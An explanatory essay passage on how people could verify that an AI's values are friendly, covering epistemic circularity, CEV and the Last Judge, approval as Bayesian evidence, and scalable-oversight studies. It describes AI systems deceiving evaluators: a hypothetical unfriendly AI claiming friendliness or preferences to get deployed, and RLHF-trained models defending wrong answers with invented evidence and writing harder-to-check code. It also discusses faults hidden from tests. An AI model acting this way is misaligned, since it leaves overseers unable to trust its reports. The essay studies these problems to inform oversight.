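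If a model does know what people value, its makers might ask it to judge whether another AI's behaviour is friendly. Its judgements would give them a criterion if it judged well and reported honestly. To check this, they would have to compare its judgements with correct ones, which they don't have.

### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers have known about this circle since antiquity. Roderick Chisholm's *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) explains it with a comparison from Descartes. Someone sorting good apples from bad ones can go by their look, feel and taste. Someone sorting good beliefs from bad ones also needs a method, but methods can be good or bad, so they need sorting too. The natural way to show that a method is good is to point to the good beliefs it yields. But if people can already tell which beliefs are good, it is unclear why they needed the method.

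Chisholm reduces the problem to the questions of what we know and how we are to decide whether we know. A sceptic says we can't answer either question until we have answered the other, so we can't answer them at all. Those whom Chisholm calls methodists start with a method and accept whatever passes it, as John Locke did when he held that real knowledge has to come from sense experience. Those he calls particularists start with things they plainly know, such as that this is a hand, and work out their methods from those.

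Chisholm was a particularist. He complained that methodists adopt a sweeping rule without giving a reason, and that Locke's rule, as David Hume developed it, ruled out most of what people know. He admitted that his own position assumed what the others denied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Problem of the Criterion* calls his positive case very thin, since it amounts to saying that we do know many things. The article also describes a compromise called reflective equilibrium, in which people start with both particular judgements and general principles and revise each in light of the other until they fit together as well as possible.

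The philosopher Michael DePaul put the problem in moral terms, asking which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. His version closely resembles the argument in the LessWrong thread. The defender of Yudkowsky's approach was a methodist, who would accept the AI's answers once theory had shown its method to be correct. The software tester would judge brain scanning by what people already know of their own wishes, and so was a particularist.

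Particularism is a sensible way to start on friendliness, because people can recognise some unfriendly acts without a definition. Similarly, Chisholm says that one can know that this is a hand without applying any test. Reliable recognition already counts as a criterion, so this observation does not show that nobody needs one, as some people think. It counts against R3, the claim that nobody has a criterion, but does not affect R2. How strongly it counts against R3 depends on how much of friendliness people can recognise, and in nearly all the clear cases friendliness is absent.

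The critics can accept all this without doubting that people know about fractures, tanks or hands. They argue only that people have too little plain knowledge about friendliness to check a method that is supposed to go far beyond it. A methodist could answer that people often build on a little knowledge, as they did when they came to trust telescopes. But people could check a telescope by pointing it at a distant ship and waiting for the ship to come in.

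### Instruments that check themselves

Letting a source establish its own reliability does not break the circle, as a case from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel (2000) shows. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) retells it. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She believes that the tank is full, notes that the gauge reads "full", and concludes that the gauge is right. After doing the same for ten days, she credits the gauge with a perfect record and decides that it is reliable.

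Roxanne's gauge is reliable, but her procedure would have given a broken gauge the same perfect record. Results that would have come out the same either way are no evidence of reliability, no matter how many she collects. Stewart Cohen called the general difficulty the problem of easy knowledge. If people can learn from a source without first knowing that it is reliable, they seem able to establish its reliability by reasoning like Roxanne's, which is far too easy. But if they must first know that it is reliable, it is hard to see how they could ever begin to learn from it.

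Barnett also describes a cruder procedure. Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and believes him when he says yes. A knave would have said yes too. An AI's assurance that it is friendly has the same weakness, since both a friendly AI and an unfriendly one that wanted people's trust would give it.

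Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne and Raymond go wrong. Many think that people may trust a source they have not checked, and that the fault lies in using the source to establish its own reliability. Barnett thinks self-assessment adds no special fault, and that Roxanne was already unjustified on the first day, when she believed the gauge about the fuel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that nobody has a completely satisfactory solution. For someone deciding whether to switch on a powerful AI, Barnett's account would be the stricter one. If he is right, an AI of unknown reliability can't be trusted even on questions that aren't about itself, such as how much fuel is in a tank or whether another AI is friendly.

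It is easy to fall into the same trap in less obvious ways. Suppose a company trains an AI to satisfy a model that acts as judge, then uses the same judge to score the finished AI. A high score shows that the training taught the AI to satisfy the judge. If the judge scores flattery as kindness, the AI will learn to flatter and still get a high score. Roxanne could avoid the trap by checking the fuel level with a dipstick a few times, and the company could avoid it by checking some of the judge's verdicts independently. But to do that, the company would need another way of telling what is friendly, just as the dipstick gives Roxanne another way of telling how much fuel there is.

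### If friendliness is whatever a fair procedure yields

All this assumes that whether an AI is friendly doesn't depend on the procedure used to decide it. To examine that assumption, it helps to use three kinds of procedural justice that the political philosopher John Rawls distinguishes in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Perfect procedural justice has a standard for the outcome and a procedure certain to meet it. For example, when several people share a cake, equal slices are fair, and having whoever cuts the cake take the last slice ensures them. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but no set of rules guarantees that, even if the court follows them all. Pure procedural justice has no separate standard for the outcome. Gambling is an example, because if people bet voluntarily, on fair terms, and nobody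 cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

If building a friendly AI is like a trial, people need some way to check outcomes so they can tell how often the procedure goes wrong. If it is like gambling, the only way to check whether a result is friendly is to check how people arrived at it, so R2 has no force. Suppose someone held that an AI is friendly when it pursues whatever goals humanity chooses in a fair vote. Inspectors could count the ballots and look for fraud without having any opinion about the goals. They would still need a criterion of fairness, which is not trivial, but people have long experience of arguing about fair votes.

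Rawls held that a pure procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out. A distribution of money isn't fair just because fair bets could have produced it. Extrapolated volition fails this condition because nobody actually becomes the better-informed person whose wishes the AI has to predict. The AI can predict those wishes wrongly, and following sound rules doesn't make a wrong prediction right, so the defender's plan is the same kind of procedure as the trial.

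An actual vote avoids that problem but has others. Most people would not call an AI friendly if it exterminated a minority, or everyone, because the vote went that way. They would be judging the outcome by a standard of their own, which limits what the procedure can decide, even if it leaves a great deal to the voters. The AI might also fail to do what the voters chose. Suppose they chose that it should reduce poverty without restricting freedom. Judging whether it has done so takes facts and interpretation, which a correct vote count does not provide. A fair procedure can settle whose wishes an AI should serve, which removes one reason for lacking a criterion, but somebody still has to recognise when the AI is serving those wishes.

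### Recognising only the worst

People may be able to spot gross harm even if they cannot recognise friendliness. Yudkowsky remarked to Hibbard that "It is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right". Testers who can spot gross harm can reject a single AI and also refute the method used to build it, because one AI that tries to poison a city shows that the method does not always produce friendly AI.

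Such rejections are safe only when the harm is beyond dispute. Someone who knew nothing about surgery would mistake an operation for a stabbing. An AI that understood much more than its testers might do things that looked just as bad to them, for equally good reasons. The testers would therefore have to reject an AI only in the worst cases, or accept that they would sometimes reject a friendly one.

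A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Imagine 100 candidate AIs, of which 1 is friendly, 9 are harmful in ways that nobody would notice and 90 are harmful in ways that anyone would. If the testers reject the 90, the chance that a remaining candidate is friendly rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. But running the same test again gains nothing, because the remaining ten will all pass again. The testers also can't calculate the 1 in 10 chance, because they would have to count the 9 that nobody can spot.

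The same gap weakens a clean record. After 10,000 trials with no recorded failure, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. If the scorers notice only one failure in ten, the limit rises to 0.3%, and if they never notice a certain kind of failure, the trials put no limit on its rate.

Builders can make matters worse by using the test to guide their design. If they change the design each time it fails and stop when it passes, they remove only the faults the test detects. Some changes may even hide a fault from the test, for example by teaching an AI to do the same harm more slowly. A tester who saw only the final version could not tell whether the builders had cured the fault or hidden it.

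### What a known criterion makes possible

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) worked out how much a test can achieve when the testers have a criterion. They wanted a short set of questions, like a driving test, that would show whether a robot shared a person's values. They represented those values as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state the robot can be in, and defined the person's reward function as correct.

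A robot's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from state s, where rewards are as the person judges them and later rewards count for less. Let V^π(s) be the expected total under the robot's own policy. The robot is aligned to within ε if V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s. It is exactly aligned if this holds for ε = 0, which means that no other policy would do better, as the person judges it, from any state.

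In one example, the robot crosses a small map of coloured squares. The person assigns 50 points to the green square where the journey ends, −1 to each white square and −50 to each blue square, which stands for water. Two questions are enough. One checks that the robot prefers finishing to crossing more white squares, and the other that it prefers white squares to water. The method assumes that the robot's reward is also a weighted sum of the same features, here the colours, so each answer gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. If they satisfy both, any route that is best by the robot's weights is also best by the person's, even if the weights differ.

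Brown and colleagues also proved that if testers can design the test environments themselves and read off the robot's whole policy in each, they need only two environments to verify alignment to within ε in an unlimited number of others with the same states and the same human reward function. Test cases usually need to resemble real use, but these don't, because the proof assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action according to some fixed reward function. The testers can therefore use its choices in the test environments to work out what the robot's reward function favors and predict how it will behave elsewhere.

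Without that assumption, the guarantee does not hold. If testers can only watch what a robot does, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment. A robot that picks at random among four actions, one of which is right, has about one chance in a million of getting ten questions in a row right. More questions make this less likely but never impossible. Checking every state would not help either, since a robot that acts at random may choose differently next time. The dissertation *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) adds that tasks like driving have too many states to check even once.

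The short tests also take the robot's answers at face value. A robot that wanted people to deploy it, and knew they would only if it preferred white squares to water, would have a reason to claim that preference. Even when a robot passes honestly, the test only verifies, in the engineers' sense, that it matches R. Validation is still needed to check that R is what people want. People often get R wrong even in narrow tasks. The dissertation mentions researchers who found major flaws in existing reward functions for self-driving cars and proposed eight sanity checks to catch them.

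Brown and colleagues tried to test robots without requiring anyone to write down a reward function. In a driving simulation, their program asked which of two routes was better, inferred a reward function from the answers, and built a test from it. When a simulated person with a hidden reward function gave the answers, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot study with real people, the resulting test was 72% accurate. A pilot study can't show how much better methods would narrow this gap. But the simulated person's answers all came from an exact reward function, and nobody knows whether real people have anything like one.

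## Asking people whether they approve of the result

People who cannot define friendliness may still be able to say whether they approve of what an AI proposes to do. Their approval might supply the criterion that, according to R3, nobody has. They would only have to react to a result that the AI had worked out. But Yudkowsky wants an AI to reach conclusions that people would not reach by themselves, and it is unclear how reliable their reactions to such conclusions would be.

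### A result its makers cannot foresee

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes a person's decision from their volition with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Harder questions take more than one extra fact. If Fred comes from an island where nobody has heard of AI, and someone asks him how to program one, he would need years of education to answer, and the present Fred might not recognise the person he would become.

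The AI therefore needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic", for inferring what Fred would want from the actual Fred. The dynamic takes in knowledge of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, along with whatever else the AI knows. It then does "something complicated", which the paper doesn't specify, and produces an estimate of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky admits that the name doesn't guarantee the procedure works, since one could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

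For humanity as a whole, the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, including how people would influence one another, and act on those that agree. Strength of feeling counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the extrapolation becomes too uncertain or contradictory, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

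Yudkowsky also sorts results by their distance from what a person thinks now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the result. At a medium distance, the person would need extended education and argument before the result seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, the present person would find the result incomprehensible. When one human decides what another would want, Yudkowsky would allow only short distances. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that, because people are bad at working out what someone else would come to think and too fond of interfering for someone's own good.

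He allows an AI to go further, but wants it to be more careful about acting than about holding back. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. As the AI extrapolates further, a "do this" should lose force faster than a "don't".

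All this is only a starting point. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to determine which dynamic people would prefer to the original one, and then to replace itself with that, or with something that is not an AI at all. The programmers therefore can't say in advance what it will do. This is intentional, because an AI that could reach only the conclusions its makers foresaw couldn't correct their mistakes. But it also means they can't check its conclusions by comparing them with what they expected.

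Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that there would be a result to check, because a prediction of what people would want covers a range of possible futures and a single volition might not fit them all. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, answers that the AI should leave alone whatever people don't agree on, such as pizza toppings. It adds that if the dynamic found no agreement even on whether an AI should kill everyone to make paperclips, the programmers would probably have defined volition in a silly way. This answer is sensible, but it means that even the proposal's defenders would judge the dynamic by its output, at least in easy cases where people already know the right result.

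Yudkowsky's plan is one of a group of proposals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to state such a goal precisely. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes his proposal as making a mathematical model of one human brain, specifying an environment for it, and basing the AI's goal on what the modelled person would conclude there. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences. Even with a perfectly precise definition of this kind, the AI's makers would not know what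 the modelled person would conclude, so they would still face a result they did not foresee.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky asked whether the programmers should look at the extrapolated outcome before irrevocably starting the AI. The dynamic might work exactly as designed and still harm people, which is a good reason to look. But he worried that looking would let people in the past veto the future. He imagined people in the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolishing slavery was a good idea if it led there. He thought something in the future was guaranteed to horrify people today, however good that future was.

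As a possible compromise, Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The judge could not ask for changes. Someone who can adjust the outcome until it suits them has in effect taken over the world, while someone who can only refuse it leaves humanity no worse off than before. Yudkowsky left it to a future theory of Friendly AI to determine whether a judge would be necessary, but he did not want anyone to trust the process blindly. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do.

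The Arbital account describes the same difficulty as a trade-off between catching bugs and avoiding moral hazard, meaning the temptation to override a result one dislikes. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and looked at its plans, they might have been horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in combat and changed the plans. If they had refused to look in order to avoid that temptation, they might have missed a bug that turned their world into paperclips. Using a single judge who could answer only yes or no would reduce the temptation, especially if the programmers learned nothing else when the answer was no. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

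A judge who can only reject results still gains some control over the outcome if the programmers keep trying. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts and warned strongly against going through sixteen. Suppose all their designs are wrong, and each has a 10% chance of winning the judge's approval, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is 10% with one attempt, 27% with three and 81% with sixteen. Arbital adds that if a design passed after a dozen attempts, it would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

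Arbital also proposes letting the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors vote yes or no on the extrapolated volition of everyone. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of them that would act without concern for others if given unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated volition then votes again, and the AI shuts down if the second vote is also no. This is meant to guard against the possibility that most of humanity, even after extrapolation, is selfish enough to approve of something like slavery.

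An extrapolated judge would understand the outcome much better than an ordinary person. But if the programmers misunderstand what extrapolation requires, the same mistake may affect both the plan and the judge. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical team that extrapolates a man called Steve and lets the result decide whether to launch. Because the team is wrong about what a human mind is, the procedure extrapolates something that is not quite Steve. The resulting mind is clever enough to see the mistake, but because it knows it did not come from a human, it feels uncomfortable vetoing anything humans have started. It therefore approves a plan that will hurt Steve. Steve doesn't object, because he never understood the problem.

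That story is far-fetched, but the post also describes more ordinary failures. The off switch may not work, and the team may have launched only because they relied on it. Reckless people may remove it because they are sure their goal is correct. Sensible people may disable it after it has stopped several launches, if they believe it is faulty and fear a rival is about to launch something worse. The post compares the judge to a seat belt, which helps a sane driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

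The post also dismisses the approval of ordinary, unextrapolated people, on the grounds that probably no human understands extrapolation well enough for their consent to mean much. This seems too strong, since someone can disapprove of a plan to turn the world into paperclips without understanding the procedure that produced it. Arbital now describes coherent extrapolated volition as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a powerful AI, and suggests that a project might agree to do it with its second.

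### The exchange of January 2014

In January 2014 two LessWrong commenters, eli_sennesh and TheOtherDave, argued over whether such a process could go wrong. Another commenter had worried about a Friendly AI being implemented incorrectly. eli_sennesh answered that the AI would get its goals from an algorithm that works out people's values by examining their brains. TheOtherDave said those goals could still have unfortunate implications. eli_sennesh replied that the algorithm would be a formally specified procedure for finding out what certain people value, so for those people its result would be "right by definition".

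TheOtherDave was baffled by this, objecting that if an implication is unfortunate for everyone, including the people whose brains the algorithm examined, calling it right by definition doesn't help them. A third commenter guessed that the trouble arises because a formal specification can still rest on a false assumption or include a step that looks justified but is slightly wrong. eli_sennesh accepted this and said that nobody regards formal specification as an easy way out, since it would first take decades of hard work.

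eli_sennesh then proposed a test. Researchers would run the algorithm on some experimental subjects and predict, behind closed doors, what the subjects would decide in serious moral situations. They would then see whether the subjects' actual decisions matched the predictions, or whether the subjects endorsed the predicted decisions when they saw them. TheOtherDave restated the proposal in four steps:

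1. Run the algorithm on a group of people, G, to get their values, V.
2. Simulate what a powerful AI would do if it pursued V.
3. Show the results to G, or ask G questions and compare their answers with the simulation.
4. Decide from their reactions whether to run the real AI on V.

TheOtherDave's simpler objection was that a flaw in the simulator could lead people to endorse a wonderful simulated world and get an awful real one. eli_sennesh answered that the program need only print what the AI would do in various situations, without simulating a world, and people would say whether they agreed. This is easier than simulating a world, but people would be judging a list of actions without seeing all the consequences.

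The other objection was to the fourth step, which TheOtherDave had been stuck on for years. TheOtherDave expected mixed reactions from the group. Some people would be delighted, some would have expected more of something they hold sacred but would defer to the computer, some would want trivial changes, some would be appalled to see such a world presented as their own values, and some would be uninterested. TheOtherDave could not tell whether such mixed reactions would mean the test had succeeded. Even if V were perfectly correct, there was no reason to expect everyone to be delighted, because V describes what people would want after a long process of learning and growing up that the people in the room have not been through.

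Asking people about particular decisions would not help much either. TheOtherDave expected that some answers would match the simulation and others wouldn't, and that the results would depend on whom the researchers asked, how they asked, and whether the subjects had eaten recently. Nobody had said beforehand which pattern of reactions would count as a failure. One would expect mixed reactions from a correct V and from many incorrect ones.

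TheOtherDave then argued that if people's deepest values differ from the ones they profess, a world arranged to suit the deepest ones will probably seem alien and rather disgusting to them. They would have to decide whether to believe their disgust or the machine. If they don't trust the machine far more than themselves, they have built it badly and should not run it, and if they do, they have no reason to check whether they approve of the result. TheOtherDave compared this check to letting a passenger override a self-driving car that drives much better than people, which is at best unnecessary and at worst dangerous.

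### What an approval is worth

The dilemma is a good one, but it assumes that people already know whether the machine understands their values better than they do, which is what the test is supposed to help them find out. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the test can help.

Let p be the probability, before anyone is asked, that the AI's result is right. Let a be the chance that people approve if it is right, and b the chance that they approve if it is wrong. After they approve, the probability that it is right is

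pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose that the probability p that a result is right is 50%, and that people approve 60% of right results (a) and 50% of wrong ones (b). Their approval raises the probability to 0.30/0.55, or about 55%, and their disapproval lowers it to 0.20/0.45, or about 44%, so asking them provides little evidence. If people approve 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, approval raises the probability to 90% and disapproval lowers it to 10%. The strength of approval as evidence depends on the ratio of a to b, so approval provides no evidence if people approve 95% of right results and 95% of wrong ones.

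The probability that a result is right after people approve it also depends on the probability beforehand. If only one result in a hundred is right to begin with, approval from the better judges raises the probability from 1% to about 8%. Asking more people helps only if they judge independently. With the weaker judges, 26 independent approvals would be enough to raise the probability from 50% to 99%, but if a million people approve because they all overlook the same thing, their approval is little more evidence than one person's.

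The values of a and b depend heavily on Yudkowsky's distances. By definition, people readily agree with a right result at a short distance once someone has explained it, so a is close to 100%. If they still object after hearing the explanation, something is probably wrong. At a long distance they can't make sense of the result, so their reaction has little to do with whether it is right, and a and b are nearly equal. Approval is therefore most informative when the AI tells people little that they couldn't have worked out themselves, but they would most like a check on results at a long distance.

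People's disapproval is informative even when the machine is very reliable. Suppose that a machine answers 99% of yes-or-no questions about someone's values correctly, that the person answers 90% correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. The machine is right and the person wrong on 9.9% of the questions (0.99 × 0.10), and the reverse is true on 0.9% (0.01 × 0.90). So when they disagree, the machine is right about 92% of the time, but its chance of being wrong has risen from 1% to about 8%, which is enough to justify delaying something irreversible. Someone deciding whether to launch an AI can usually wait, unlike TheOtherDave's passenger, who has to react in a second.

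If the machine were 99.99% reliable, it would be wrong in fewer than one disagreement in a thousand, and TheOtherDave's conclusion would be hard to reject. But nobody could justify that figure without comparing a great many of the machine's answers with correct ones. The same is true of a and b. People can estimate how often they approve of wrong results only from cases where somebody knows the results were wrong.

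### Four replies to the dilemma

eli_sennesh had several replies, which would improve the test to different degrees. One was to run the extraction again, perhaps on separate samples of people, and see whether it gives similar answers. If the answers differ widely, something is wrong with the method or with the idea that people share such values. If they agree, that shows less, since a bathroom scale that adds three kilos will do so every morning. eli_sennesh claimed only that agreement would show that the procedure does what its creators specified.

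That leaves the question of whether the creators specified the right thing. To check this, eli_sennesh advised inspecting the program's construction and inputs and asking its creators about it. This is sound advice and might uncover a mistake that no survey would reveal. But inspectors can't tell whether the specification describes what people "really want" without some idea of what that is. They would be validating the procedure as well as verifying it, which again requires a criterion.

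eli_sennesh also wanted a higher standard of approval. As with consent to sex, active enthusiasm should be the minimum, and designers should treat quiet acquiescence as a strong sign to stop. They should listen especially to the people who are appalled and to those who merely defer to the computer, and try to change the goal until both groups actively agree. Bayes' rule shows why a higher standard can help. Suppose that 95% of right results and 80% of wrong ones get at least grudging acceptance. Acceptance then raises 50% only to about 54%. If 40% of right results and 10% of wrong ones arouse enthusiasm, enthusiasm raises it to 80%. The designers would reject most of the right results, but that is a reasonable price if they can try again safely. Changing the goal until everybody is enthusiastic is riskier, because it selects for whatever makes people enthusiastic, and that need not be what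 is good for them.

TheOtherDave argued that the further one extrapolates, the less likely people are to endorse the result. The best reply came from eli_sennesh, who said this assumes people rarely endorse smart ideas, and gave life extension and marrying for love as counterexamples. Many parents who arranged their children's marriages would have disputed the second, but the general point, that many ideas are hard to find but easy to judge, is correct. Composing a good tune, for example, takes much more skill than enjoying one. If friendliness is like that, people can approve of results they could not have foreseen, and the makers' lack of foresight does no harm.

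Hibbard wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting, rather than have people make a single judgement on the whole future. He took Yudkowsky to want an AI that computes a final volition in advance. If people could respond after every modest step, each result would differ only a little from what they thought at the time, and their approval is most informative when that difference is small. But this works only if the steps are reversible and the AI doesn't change people's opinions between steps in ways they would object to.

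TheOtherDave pointed out that even a procedure whose proposals people reliably endorse may go wrong when an AI carries them out. eli_sennesh eventually conceded that the process could fail and that nobody yet knows whether people would endorse their own extracted values, but thought researchers could still do a lot to reduce the risk. TheOtherDave thought people might have to accept the risk if the alternative was more likely to end in disaster.

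### Approval that an AI has not earned

So far a and b have been fixed, but they may change if engineers train an AI to win approval, because the AI may learn to make wrong results look right. If it does, b rises, and approval becomes more frequent but weaker evidence.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training language models. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to imitate their ratings, and engineers train the model to score highly with that program. Wen and colleagues applied it to two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote computer programs.

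For each question about a passage, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already established which answer was correct. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, gave them three minutes with each passage, and asked them to judge the model's choice. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more when they were right, and they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after its training.

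The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the source of the ratings, but it barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, in one version of the reading task, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on the programming task. After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

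The study also gives some idea of b. In the same version of the reading task, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times. Even if they had approved every correct answer, their approval could have raised a 50% probability that an answer was correct to at most 71% (1/1.41) before the training and 61% (1/1.651) after it.

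Checking a program is only as reliable as the tests used. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark had an average of 34, and a wrong program that passed the simple tests looked just like a correct one. This is a problem for the argument that some ideas are hard to find but easy to judge, because programs are a standard example of something easier to check than to write.

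The experiment has limits. The models had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and were far less capable than the best models of 2024. The evaluators were short of time, and a Last Judge would presumably get more than ten minutes. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They chose this reward because it resembled what their evaluators did, but it makes the result for programs less surprising. The reading task is better evidence, particularly the version that used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. In that version, approval rose by 9.4 points, and approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

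Wen and colleagues could detect all this only because they knew the correct answers. Someone who saw only the approval ratings would have concluded that the training had improved both models, and people judging whether an AI is friendly may have only approval ratings to use.

A very persuasive AI would raise a similar problem even if nobody had trained it to win approval. Persuasion can be honest, and people may be glad afterwards that they changed their minds. But a system that can persuade people of a good plan can probably also persuade them of a bad one, so their agreement is stronger evidence of its skill than of the plan's quality.

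This matters most for results at a medium distance, which people accept only after extended education and argument. If the AI does the educating, its skill at persuasion affects the verdict. Restricting the judge to one bit doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what the judge can tell the programmers. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would "shut up and help" without arguing with people or showing them its reasoning, so that they would keep developing their own philosophies. Such an AI would have less chance to persuade the judge. But the judge would then have to assess a medium-distance result without an explanation that might make its merits clear, unless other people could work one out themselves.

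## Checking the process on cases with known answers

People without a criterion for friendliness can still test a process on other tasks. They choose a task where the AI's supervisors don't know the right answers but someone else does. The supervisors do their best, and whoever knows the answers scores the result. If a method of supervision keeps succeeding in such trials, people may have reason to rely on it where nobody knows the answers. Researchers who work this way accept the critics' premise R1, that someone must have checked results of the process or of relevantly similar ones, and they hope their trial tasks are similar enough.

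### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that researchers practise on existing models that are, or could be, better than people at a particular task. Researchers call her design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts question or train the model until they are convinced that it answers reliably, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then judge the result. In Cotra's illustration, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on large amounts of both medical research and nonsense.

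In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. One group of participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another group answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. Each group answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and 100 without it.

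| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the chatbot, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants who used the chatbot did better than participants alone or the chatbot alone. They asked it about each possible answer separately, restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself, and demanded quotations they could look up in the story.

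They were worse at judging when they were right. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was correct only 81% of the time. The chatbot's help raised their average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, and they sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them. People who supervise an AI without a criterion can rely only on that kind of confidence.

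Unlike such supervisors, the participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes a major difficulty, that of recognising when a method has become reliable enough to use. The researchers also excluded the best participant in each of the two groups of five, because these participants scored 84% and 89% without help and sandwiching needs supervisors who know less than the model.

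The long-term aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, without expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. If a method did this on 20 tasks out of 20, its failure rate on tasks of the same kind could still be as high as 14%, by the rule for clean records. All 20 would also be tasks for which experts exist, but there may be no experts on friendliness. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that tasks that need such methods are by definition tasks that humans struggle to evaluate. The survey leaves open how overseers should respond when an AI trained by such a method seems to them to be misbehaving. TheOtherDave raised the same difficulty about people who are disgusted by what a machine presents as their own values.

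### Weak supervisors and strong students

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the non-experts with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those faulty labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what the student could achieve. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

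PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 if the student matched the large model trained on correct answers. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same measure.

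The PGR was positive in nearly every setting, meaning that the student usually did better than its supervisor instead of just imitating it. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned a lot about many tasks from its training on text, so the labels only have to indicate which task people want done. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to be right about friendliness where its programmers are wrong, because they show that a machine trained on flawed judgements can judge better than whoever supplied them.

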